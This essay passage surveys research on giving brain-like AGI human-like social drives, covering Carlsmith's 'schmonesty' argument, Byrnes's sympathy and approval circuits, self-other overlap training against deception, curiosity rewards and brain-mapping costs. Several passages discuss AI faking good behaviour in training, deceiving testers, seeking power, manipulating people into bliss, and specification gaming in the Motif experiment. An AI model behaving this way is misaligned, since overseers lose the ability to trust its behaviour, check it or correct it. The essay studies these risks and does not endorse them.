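The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such judgements don't have to be perfect. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by current methods will have strange, inhuman motives and that a superintelligent one would kill everyone. Carlsmith agrees that the motives may well be strange, and that an AI that reshaped the whole future around slightly wrong values would probably make that future worthless. But he doesn't think anyone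 should build an AI to do that. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this leaves much more room for error.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is safe if the two also match in the dangerous situations it meets. Two honest people might disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lie, but we could still reasonably trust both of them in everyday life. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, yet they correctly label most new photographs of cats. Finding the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of their concept of a cat. He thinks honesty should work like the classifier, by filtering out dishonest actions, and that the AI need not search for the most honest action possible.

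Suppose schmonesty gives the wrong answer in 1 out of every 1,000 dangerous situations. An AI would have about a 90% chance of answering correctly in all of 100 such situations, but almost no chance of doing so in all of 10,000. If only 1 wrong answer in 100 leads to disaster, the AI has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster over those 10,000 situations. Limiting the AI's opportunities to do harm, which Carlsmith also recommends, would therefore help as much as improving its motives.

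But the calculation treats the mistakes as random, and a planner doesn't choose plans at random. If its main goal conflicts with schmonesty, it will search for plans that achieve the goal and still count as schmonest, so it will find the mistakes far more often than 1 time in 1,000. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight to give such motives, since too little lets the AI override them and too much makes the AI useless. He is also very worried that an AI might fake good behaviour in training. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs that are smarter than people, and puts most of his hope in less powerful AIs that could help find something better.

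His optimism draws heavily on language models, which learn human concepts such as honesty early in training and generalise reasonably well to new situations. But a brain-like AGI might form its concepts in a different order and learn what to want before it understood honesty.

Carlsmith also hopes that developers can raise an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to do harm, then train and test it at that fixed level before trusting it with anything dangerous. This would be harder with a brain-like AGI, which would keep learning while it worked. Its designers would have to keep retesting it, or show that its concept of honesty changed slowly enough for the old results to still apply.

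## Could human social drives be built into a machine?

Some people stay honest when lying would benefit them, and some look after strangers who can never return the help. If Byrnes is right that every human motive comes from a reward function, at least one reward function can produce honesty and compassion. He has spent years trying to work out which parts of the human reward function produce these traits, because he hopes to write something similar for an AGI.

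In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then AGIs that are sufficiently like people must be too, and if people aren't, humanity is in trouble whatever anyone builds. The logic is sound, but a lot depends on how similar to people the AGIs would have to be. Human drives have only operated in creatures with human bodies and childhoods, living among others of roughly equal strength, and even there they have produced plenty of cruelty. Byrnes therefore doesn't want to copy them wholesale.

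### Reading someone else's feelings

Suppose a man notices that a colleague is upset. His cortex has a concept of being upset, but his hardwired circuits can't read it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem by reusing the connections that handle the man's own feelings.

The proposal starts with a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that indicates when someone is thinking of another member of their species. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch the signal on. Learned predictors also switch it on when someone thinks of a person who isn't present.

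Another predictor learns to recognise the man's own pleasure and displeasure from his concepts of feelings. It learns only while he is paying attention to his own body, so all it learns is that the thought of feeling bad goes with feeling bad. This association gives the hardwired circuits a way to detect a learned concept.

When the conspecific signal comes on, the man's brain briefly stops attending to sensations from his own body. His concepts of feelings can then fit the rest of his thoughts, which are about his colleague. The predictor responds to displeasure as usual, but because the conspecific signal is on, the hardwired circuits treat the displeasure as hers. This takes a fraction of a second, and he doesn't have to imagine himself in her position.

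Byrnes distinguishes this from an ordinary learned reaction to a person. An employee whose boss bullies him learns to feel tense when she approaches, whatever her mood. A separate predictor sends his brainstem a signal indicating whether she seems tense.

The circuit can handle only feelings. If the man imagines his colleague looking at a saxophone, his brainstem can't use that information, because it has no concept of saxophones. Byrnes infers that innate social drives respond to what other people seem to feel, and never directly to what they see or believe.

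Two more settings determine the man's reaction. One runs from friend to enemy, and the other is his level of arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems. Leaving out the details, the reward is roughly

reward = friend setting × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

### One act of kindness

In a hypothetical example, Leila's laptop charger breaks just before a video job interview, and her colleague Martin has a spare. He regards her as a friend (+1) and the encounter as moderately important (0.5), and she seems very miserable (−6). The reward is 1 × 0.5 × −6 = −3, so noticing her feels bad to Martin.

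Martin thinks about going back to his work, but he pictures Leila still miserable, so that thought feels bad too. Then he thinks of lending her the charger and pictures her calm again. That thought brings relief, so he acts on it and gets up. If he had regarded her as an enemy (−1), the same misery would have given him a reward of +3, and he would have enjoyed watching it.

Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. It could explain why Martin helps, but if Leila calms down, it only returns him to how he felt before he noticed the problem. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes observes that people usually end up feeling better than that, and he attributes the difference to Approval Reward.

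As Leila takes the charger, she looks Martin in the eye and smiles. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers of the conspecific signal, and it also raises his arousal. With her apparent pleasure at 6 and the importance at 1, he gets a reward of 6. She is thinking about him as this happens, so his brain learns to value her feeling good about him. Byrnes explains this with the same circuit. People make eye contact or say hello when they are thinking of the person in front of them, so the circuit fires most strongly when somebody is forming an opinion of the person who has it.

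| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to feel good | Approval Reward: I want them to feel good about me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

A week later, Martin finds a wallet in an empty corridor. He imagines what Leila would think if she saw him keep it, and just imagining it is unpleasant. Byrnes thinks people briefly imagine how others see them perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that the small rewards they get from this are what we call pride. Pride can make people follow a norm even when nobody is there to enforce it.

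This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he is less confident about the particular drives, which he calls "oversimplified at best", than about the detectors. If sympathy and the desire for approval come from the same circuit, it is unclear why some people crave admiration but have little compassion. Byrnes answers that people differ in what triggers the circuit, so someone who reacts to eye contact but hardly reacts to a distant voice will mostly learn to seek approval. He predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

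### Does empathy come free with learning?

Beren Millidge, one of the researchers who questioned expected free energy, argued in 2023 that concern for others is a by-product of having a good world model. If so, the circuit would be unnecessary. An agent can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how good a new one is by comparing it with familiar ones. A good world model will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, so an agent that dislikes its own pain should also dislike hers to some degree. Millidge adds that evolution can develop this basic empathy further but has in many cases reduced it, for example towards rivals.

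Byrnes responds in *Against empathy-by-default* by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but after one bite she judges the two separately. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might at first enjoy seeing another child hugged. But the sight never brings her the touch that made hugs rewarding, so it soon loses its value, just as the fear of a hidden spider would fade without a learned predictor.

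Byrnes's own circuit would have the same problem if its predictor learned constantly. Martin's predictor would learn that Leila's misery doesn't come with his own, and it would stop responding to her. The circuit avoids this because the predictor learns only while Martin is attending to his own body. Byrnes accepts that the overlap between self and other exists and may be an ingredient of human empathy, but he denies that it can last without some mechanism to protect it.

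One reader suggested that people predict each other by simulating them, and that simulating someone's feelings stirs up the same feelings in oneself. Another replied that when he comes from behind to win a strategy game, he models his opponent's dismay quite well and chuckles at it. The psychopathic offenders could empathise when asked but seldom did so unprompted, which also suggests that concern for others isn't automatic.

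A third reader pointed out that a small child's meals depend on other people's moods, which might teach the child to value their happiness. Byrnes thinks this lesson would disappear once the child could manage alone. He spent his childhood learning that driving was dangerous and forbidden for him, for example, but started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. His answer is persuasive, and it matters even more for a machine, because an AGI that valued people's happiness only because it depended on them would have no reason to continue once it stopped needing them.

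### Sotala's shorter route

The writer Kaj Sotala is more hopeful in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would prefer. Sotala thinks people simulate each other this way in nearly every encounter. Caring about someone then takes only one small addition, a reward when the simulated person gets what she wants.

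One of his friends collects ball-jointed dolls. The dolls don't interest him, but he enjoys the thought of her finding a new one, and he would want to know if she lost interest in them. An attractive feature of his proposal is that the drive follows the friend's own wishes. Sympathy Reward follows her pleasure, which can conflict with her wishes, as when she wants to finish a painful marathon.

An AI has to predict what people want in order to follow their instructions. Sotala therefore expects ordinary progress in AI to supply most of what a caring machine would need, and concludes that alignment might be fairly easy.

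A commenter objected that an AGI will also understand the idea of not killing everyone, and that one could just as well say it needs only a small addition to value that. Making the addition is the hard part, because designers would have to find out which of the AGI's thoughts are simulations of somebody's preferences, and decide what it should do when that person is drunk or brainwashed. Sotala replied that a network may naturally learn to fulfill people's preferences if they train it to predict and please them, much as networks turned out to learn language naturally. He said he didn't know which design and reward would produce this.

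The commenter's argument is stronger. Sotala describes a servant who hates his master but has to model the master's wishes carefully to avoid punishment. A swindler also models a victim's wishes carefully. Prediction is necessary for the kind of care Sotala describes, but the servant and the swindler both predict well without caring. Sotala also concedes that an AI might attach itself to the preferences of one person or group and impose them on everybody else.

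### Agents with empathy built in

Several researchers have tried to build empathy into AI directly instead of waiting for it to emerge. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences models it on the brain. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), by Feifei Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, describes agents with a network in which seeing another agent's distress activates the representation of their own. This activation alters a simulated dopamine signal, so relieving the other agent's distress becomes rewarding. The agents rescued partners in trouble, even when this conflicted with their own interests, and those with stronger empathy did so more readily.

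These results show that shared distress can motivate an agent to help once it recognises distress. The designers of a small simulated world can decide in advance what distress looks like, but a brain-like AGI would have to recognise it in people, including those who say they are fine.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues gave language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and trained the models to respond to both with more similar internal activity. They then tested whether the models would mislead a burglar about which room contained an expensive object.

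| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

These effects are large, and the training did little or no harm to the models' general abilities, but it is much less clear that the models became kinder or more honest. A model that had partly confused itself with the burglar would name the room it would choose for itself, which is the honest answer in this test. That answer also helps someone rob the user, so a caring model might well have lied. A better test would let the model gain by deceiving an innocent person whose goals differ from the model's.

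The method addresses Byrnes's objection to Millidge because the researchers force the overlap to appear instead of relying on it to survive by itself. But their models stopped learning when training ended, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning and would have a strong incentive to relearn the difference between itself and other people.

### Sympathy without pride

If someone got the whole circuit working in an AGI but used Sympathy Reward alone, Byrnes expects that the AGI would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, by whatever means. A sufficiently powerful one might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace humanity with some material that does nothing but feel pleasure.

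Byrnes thinks people feel a faint pull in this direction too. Sympathy gives a woman some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but Approval Reward stops her, because she would be ashamed to be the kind of person who did it.

Sympathy can also make people look away. Noticing other people's suffering is unpleasant, and the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to think about something else, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or actually fine. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend, and he again attributes this partly to approval, since people admire compassion. An AGI with sympathy but no pride could avoid this discomfort by avoiding news about the people it had harmed.

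Approval Reward alone would be no safer. An AGI that mainly wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. Byrnes wants a balance of the two drives, though he finds their combined effects harder to predict than the effects of either alone.

He argues that a good balance exists. An extremely weak Sympathy Reward has no effect and an extremely strong one overrides everything else, so some range of strengths in between should have an effect without taking over. He grants that this argument isn't conclusive, because the range could be very narrow and might move. An AGI that was well balanced in the laboratory might lose its balance when it discovered an easier way to produce bliss, just as the paperclip maker took over once it had a better invention.

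### Who counts as a person?

Byrnes's notes discuss three ways the plan could fail even if the circuit worked. The first concerns whom the AGI would care about. Humans fail to sympathize with some people they should, such as slaves, and sympathize with some things they probably shouldn't, such as teddy bears. Their sympathies can also change quickly. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to worry about them after reading a blog post or hearing friends talk.

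For an AGI, Byrnes would use ordinary image and speech recognition to detect people but not animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, because most people want them treated well when this requires no sacrifice. This is a weak guarantee, since people often treat farm animals badly when treating them well would require one. Detectors for faces and voices would also respond to an animated character, and they could miss a person who communicates only in writing.

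### Decency without equals

Approval Reward may keep people decent only because others could catch them. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could find lies that nobody would detect, so it might never picture getting caught.

Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist points out that some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They can't be hoping to manipulate the cartoon character's opinion, the optimist argues, so their pride must concern how they act and not just what they get. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he happily contradicts people in public even when they will think less of him for it. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as an honest person.

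The pessimist says that absolute power corrupts. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, believing that he stayed sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. Lee's government detained opponents without trial, which may weaken the example. Lee also had to consider voters, colleagues and foreign governments, while the AGI in this scenario would have nobody it needed to consider. Byrnes ends up thinking that some pride can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

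Byrnes describes two ways someone could become a proud wine expert. They may take up wine because people they admire love it. Or they may love wine first, come to admire others who share their enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AGI because every reward will involve its supervisor expressing approval, but only some will involve honesty. The AGI will therefore probably learn to impress the supervisor.

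Byrnes prefers the second route, which starts with a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Such an AGI might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. He imagines it as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would tell people its conclusions about the dangers of AI, whether or not they wanted to hear them. This is his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

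Byrnes acknowledges that he largely modeled this AGI on himself. His account of his own honesty may be right, but it rests on his introspection alone, and many people who love solving puzzles are willing to lie about other things. His plan depends most on enjoyment of an activity turning into pride in it, and he is unsure how that happens.

### A slow drift towards bliss

The remaining worry is that desires about outcomes will gradually override pride and respect for norms. An AGI that wanted bliss for everyone and also wanted to follow society's rules might change the rules slightly each year. Each change would comply with the rules at the time, but after a century people might approve of putting everyone on heroin drips.

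Byrnes's optimist replies that an AGI that respects norms could notice that its actions were adding up to a change people today would hate, and object to those actions for that reason. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes now thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable.

His reply works only if the AGI is proud of protecting what people want now. If it is proud of following whatever rules are in force, it could watch the whole process and find nothing wrong. The designers would therefore have to get right what the AGI is proud of, as well as how strong its pride is.

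### Leaving out the spite

Human social drives also produce revenge, bullying and endless competition for status, which is an obvious objection to copying them. If Byrnes's circuit is correct, some of this would be easy to remove. Designers could fix the friend setting at positive, so the AGI would never enjoy anyone's suffering or want to provoke anyone. It could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim.

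The circuit uses the agent's own feelings to recognise other people's, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests that designers may have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AGI to learn about it.

Status-seeking would be much harder to remove, because in his account it comes from the same Approval Reward as pride. Unlike the parents of a teenager, the designers could choose whose approval the AGI wanted. They would also have to let it talk with those people. An AGI could learn sympathy from watching videos, but it couldn't learn to seek approval that way, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AGI.

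The AGI would also need labelled concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch people until it forms such concepts, then having engineers find and label them. He says this would be easier with a complete account of how human emotions and moods work, which nobody has.

### How to test the circuit

Experiments on rats show something like selective compassion. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats would free a trapped stranger of a familiar strain but not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. This fits a friend setting that depends on experience, but it doesn't show that rats read each other's feelings in the way Byrnes proposes. As he says, a rat might simply have an innate liking for the sound of a happy squeak.

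A sharper test would use Byrnes's claim that one predictor covers both an animal's own displeasure and its companion's. If researchers silenced that predictor, a rat should stop helping even if it could still hear the squeaks. If they silenced the conspecific signal instead, the rat should stop helping but react normally to its own pain. Byrnes has found no evidence that rats will work to make a hated rat suffer. If they never do, the sign-flipping part of the circuit either is missing in rats or doesn't exist.

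Byrnes's most distinctive prediction about people concerns attention. The brain produces a small measurable response to each heartbeat, and if Byrnes is right, this response should dip for a fraction of a second when somebody makes eye contact. A dip wouldn't prove the rest of the circuit, because any interesting sight might cause one. Researchers would need to compare faces with equally striking objects.

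Researchers could test the dispute with Millidge using simulated agents. They could build two groups with the same version of the circuit, except that in one group the predictor would never stop learning. Byrnes would expect sympathy to fade in that group and last in the other. If it lasted in both, much of his machinery would be unnecessary.

The researchers could then make one agent far stronger than its companions, make sure they could not catch it cheating, and give it a button that would fill them with pleasure even though they had said they did not want this. If the agent pressed the button, that would confirm Byrnes's fear about sympathy. If it left the button alone for thousands of rounds, while still learning and finding new ways to get what it wanted, that would be the first experimental evidence that this kind of pride can last when one agent is much stronger than the others.

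## How soon could a working motivation system be built?

Engineers could soon run the pleasure-button test on a simulated agent, but not on a brain-like AGI, because nobody has built one. How long a working motivation system will take depends on whether "working" means that it produces a capable agent, reproduces human drives, or gives people good reason to trust it. Engineers can check capability by giving the agent tasks. To check for human drives, they first have to find out what those drives are. Trustworthiness is the hardest to check, because a capable agent with bad motives could behave well during the tests.

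### Enough motivation for a capable agent

Byrnes thinks a motivation system that merely produces a capable agent might be easy to build. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he suggests that a curiosity drive and a bias towards people and language might be enough, perhaps with some signals that help set up the learner's network. The bias towards language needs only a program that can tell reasonably accurately whether a sound is speech, which is trivial to build with today's tools. Given a learning subsystem as good as the brain's, he thinks a competent researcher might succeed after a couple of tries.

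He is very unsure of this guess and says the job could be extremely hard. Nobody can test the guess yet, because it assumes a learner that doesn't exist. Each try means training an agent from scratch, so two tries could take a weekend with a fast learner or several years with a slow one.

A bias towards speech could also go wrong, because an agent rewarded for every minute of speech it heard could leave a radio on. If it were rewarded only for speech it was still learning to predict, it would soon get no reward from a repeated recording. Combining the bias towards speech with a drive to improve predictions might therefore work better than either would alone.

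### Curiosity and the television

Researchers have tested curiosity rewards quite thoroughly in games. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 games and simulated environments with no reward except curiosity. Each agent predicted what would happen next and got a larger reward the worse its prediction was. Many of the agents made good progress, partly because losing a life in a game usually sends the player back to a familiar starting point, where the agent predicts well and so earns little reward.

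The researchers then put a television in a maze and let the agents change the channel at random. Practice could not improve their predictions of the next picture, so the television was an endless source of reward. The agents took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, though some eventually did.

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. The made-up figures below compare the two rewards for an agent that looks at each object four times.

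| Object | Prediction error on each look | Total reward for error | Total reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random television | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Combination lock | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 18 | 7 |

Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, rather than for encountering errors, will lead it to study the lock instead of watching television. In practice, errors fluctuate, so the agent needs many observations to distinguish improvement from chance. Rewarding improvement also wouldn't stop it from studying clouds forever, which was Byrnes's worry about relying on curiosity alone.

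Burda and colleagues tried another remedy later in 2018. They gave the agent a fixed, randomly wired network that turned each picture into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to produce the same list. The second network's error is high on unfamiliar pictures, so it serves as the curiosity reward. The agent no longer has to predict the next picture, so randomness in what comes next matters much less. With this reward, agents beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge.

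The agents also kept playing near dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they knew how to get, which the researchers hadn't intended. For example, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull. Dangerous situations are hard to survive for long, so they stayed unfamiliar and kept attracting the agents.

Curiosity rewards can get an inexperienced agent to explore, but they are less useful to one that already has a good model and a task, as AXIOM's results suggested. This fits Byrnes's view that an AGI could do without built-in curiosity after its early training. No experiment has shown that curiosity and a bias towards people would take an agent from knowing nothing to general intelligence.

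### Searching for the reward automatically

A computer search might find the right drives, so that designers don't have to guess them. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto ran such a search in 2009. They separated the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures how well its whole life went. Their program tried many reward functions, let agents live and learn with each one, and kept the one whose agents had the highest average fitness.

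In one of their simulated worlds, fitness depended only on how often the agent was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function also rewarded relieving thirst. In another, food sometimes appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best function rewarded opening boxes, even empty ones, so agents practised early, in a way that would have looked like play to an observer, and were ready when the food came.

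The best reward differed from the fitness measure because the agents had short lives and limited abilities. An agent that could foresee everything would not have needed a reward for opening an empty box. This result supports Marblestone's argument about intermediate rewards.

Trying every possible reward function quickly becomes impractical. A reward function with ten terms, each with five possible strengths, has 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million versions. If each agent took an hour to train, trying them one after another would take over 1,100 years. Practical methods therefore have to be more selective about which version to try next.

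Language models are good at making such guesses. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. It trains a simulated robot with each one, then feeds the results back to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. It also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen.

Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues published the same year, has a language model choose between pairs of events in the game NetHack, then trains a reward function on the choices. Agents that learned from this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained directly on the score.

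Motif also led to specification gaming. In one task, the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. Some agents learned to eat a monster's corpse that caused hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle. The success check then counted reaching one of these monsters as reaching the Oracle.

All of these automatic search methods need a measure of success. Eureka's tasks came with one, and Singh's team wrote their own. People can measure capability fairly well, so automatic search could well find the drives that a capable agent needs. But nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an agent cares about people, and a powerful search would exploit the flaws in a poor one.

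### The cost of mapping human drives

To reproduce human drives, researchers would need to know how those drives work in the brain. They have made some progress in animals. Marblestone's Asterisk essay mentions circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company, others that help control mating, and circuits that experimenters found by tickling rats.

Detailed catalogues of brain cells now exist too. In 2023, the Allen Institute in Seattle sorted about 4 million mouse brain cells into more than 5,300 clusters by which genes were active. Marblestone cites another 2023 study, by Fei Chen and colleagues, that found a disproportionate share of the cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that Byrnes's theory predicts this, because a learner can reuse the same few parts but a hardwired system needs special parts for each job. In 2025, a team led from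 Cambridge published an atlas of more than 430,000 cells from the human hypothalamus.

A catalogue of cells doesn't show how they connect, so researchers also make wiring maps from thin slices of brain under an electron microscope.

| Brain tissue | Size | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whole adult fruit fly brain (2024) | 139,255 neurons | About 33 person-years of correcting errors |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025) | More than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections | A US government programme of about $100 million, which also paid for related work |
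| Whole mouse brain (not yet mapped) | About 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres | Billions of dollars, according to a 2023 report for Wellcome, a medical charity |

Software traces most of the fibres in these brain maps, and people correct its mistakes. If a mouse brain took as much correction per neuron as the fly brain did, it would require more than 16,000 years of human work, so a full map depends on better software. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, hopes to reduce the cost of mapping a mouse brain to around $100 million.

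A map of the brain's hardwired parts might be more useful than a map of the cortex. If Byrnes is right, each mouse's cortex stores what that mouse has learned, but a map of one mouse's hypothalamus should largely apply to others. Work in flies is already encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring map and used it to predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Experiments confirmed most of their predictions.

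Wiring maps leave out a lot that matters for motivation. The hypothalamus releases many chemicals that spread beyond the connections between cells, and a wiring map doesn't show when they act or how strongly. Biologists have had a wiring map of a worm with only 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from the map. To learn what a circuit does, they have to record from it or switch it on and off in a living animal.

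They can do that in mice but rarely in people, and mice may have no equivalent of guilt or pride. The human hypothalamus is also about 4 cubic centimetres, eight times the volume of an entire mouse brain. Marblestone thinks the mapping projects needed to test Byrnes's theory would probably take more than a few years to produce results. Building a faithful copy of human social drives might take more than 20 years.

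Byrnes wants to simplify a few circuits rather than copy them faithfully, and he hopes that would be enough. Engineers could try a simplified version as soon as they had a suitable learner. But the more they simplify the drives, the less they can rely on the fact that human drives already produce some decent people.

### Forecasts and their conditions

Few of the researchers in this debate have given dates, and their forecasts concern different things.

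| Forecaster | Forecast | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2015 | 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040 | Human-level AI of any kind |
| LeCun, 2024 | Years, if not a decade | Getting all the parts of his design to work |
| Hawkins, 2025 | Not a 20-year project | A practical software base for the Thousand Brains Theory |
| Marblestone, 2025 | More than a few years | Results from brain mapping that could test Byrnes's theory |
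| Byrnes, January 2026 | 5 to 25 years | Superintelligent brain-like AGI |

Byrnes gives a range of 2031 to 2051 but adds that the true date could be earlier or later. It depends mostly on when somebody works out how the cortex learns. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he writes that nobody knows this today. He thinks somebody could plausibly work it out within a decade or two, and that improving the program and training it at full scale would add only a couple of years.

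Hawkins made his remark on The Jim Rutt Show, when about seven people were working on his project. He was talking about software that other people could build on, so he wasn't predicting when a machine would have human-level intelligence, let alone a complete set of motives. He compared his confidence to his early belief that billions of people would own handheld computers. He was right about that, but it is weak evidence that he is right about this.

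LeCun still sees a long way to go. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. These examples concern understanding the physical world, so a breakthrough in world models could come while the social drives in his cost module are still only a brief proposal.

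None of these forecasts gives a date for a motivation system that people could trust.

### Money for learners

Investors have recently put a lot of money into alternatives to language models. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money.

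Silver has founded a company in London called Ineffable Intelligence. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) values it at $5.1 billion, including the new money, and describes its mission as creating a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Silver and Sutton set out this programme in their paper on experience, but the announcement gives no date for achieving it. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that the company was still worth about $5 billion and had given six senior recruits the title of cofounder.

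The Astera Institute, where Byrnes is a research fellow, has the closest links to neuroscience. In December 2025, Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, then announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI. George had worked at Google DeepMind and, before that, with Hawkins on theories of the cortex.

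Astera's two teams plan to share their results, so discoveries about the brain could quickly reach the people building AI. George's team will study the learning agent itself: how it adapts to change, organises its memories and works out which actions led to a reward. Astera also wants its AGI to be safe and aligned, but its announcement doesn't describe any work on deciding which events should be rewarding.

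This money makes a capable learner more likely to arrive early in Byrnes's range, but it may do much less to advance the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that people neglect the reward function, including those who hope to build AGI through RL in as little as 10 or 20 years.

### Could language models get there first?

Language models could make these forecasts irrelevant by reaching general intelligence without a brain-like design. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

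Byrnes discussed this progress in February 2026 with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He admitted that if someone had made him guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what language models can now do. He has also stopped saying that they will "plateau", because a system can keep improving without becoming a general intelligence, as chess programs do. But he still thinks that language models can't keep building new ideas on top of earlier ones as people do.

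Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. He expects the models to fail, because most of their knowledge is in their weights, which stop changing after training. Anything they discover later has to fit in the text they are working on. People who regularly pack groceries develop a feel for what goes where, and Byrnes gives this as an everyday example of what the models lack.

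Shapira replied that a second program could take notes on the model's work and retrain it every few days. Byrnes doubts this would work, but adds that if somebody did find a way to make language models learn without limit, the models would become more ruthless and less friendly. Developers would then face the problem of writing a good reward again, even though nobody had copied the brain.

LeCun is more dismissive of language models. In Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he calls them an unviable path to human-like intelligence. He may be right about their limits, but they could still help researchers develop the approach he prefers.

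There is some evidence that AI systems already speed up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Sayash Kapoor's colleagues and other researchers have asked for independent checks on such claims, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) offers one. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

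Language models will probably help most where a computer can run the experiment and score the result. They can already write reward functions and could soon build many of the simulated worlds in which to test them. They could also correct maps of the brain's wiring. They will speed up animal experiments less, because a mouse still takes weeks to grow up. Language models will therefore probably speed up progress toward a capable agent more than progress toward understanding human drives.

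### What nobody has demonstrated

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes prepares for a situation in which one group already has a powerful brain-like AGI that is indifferent to people, and its programmers know this but can't fix it. He assumes that other groups will build their own within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months. If so, researchers would have very little time to develop a trustworthy motivation system once they had a capable agent to test it on.

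A convincing demonstration would need an agent that kept learning and was clever enough to deceive its testers. Its designers would fix the reward function before the agent gained new abilities and met temptations they hadn't foreseen. The agent should turn down chances to gain power or mislead people, even when it had good reason to think nobody would find out. Other groups should get the same result when they train new agents from different starting points.

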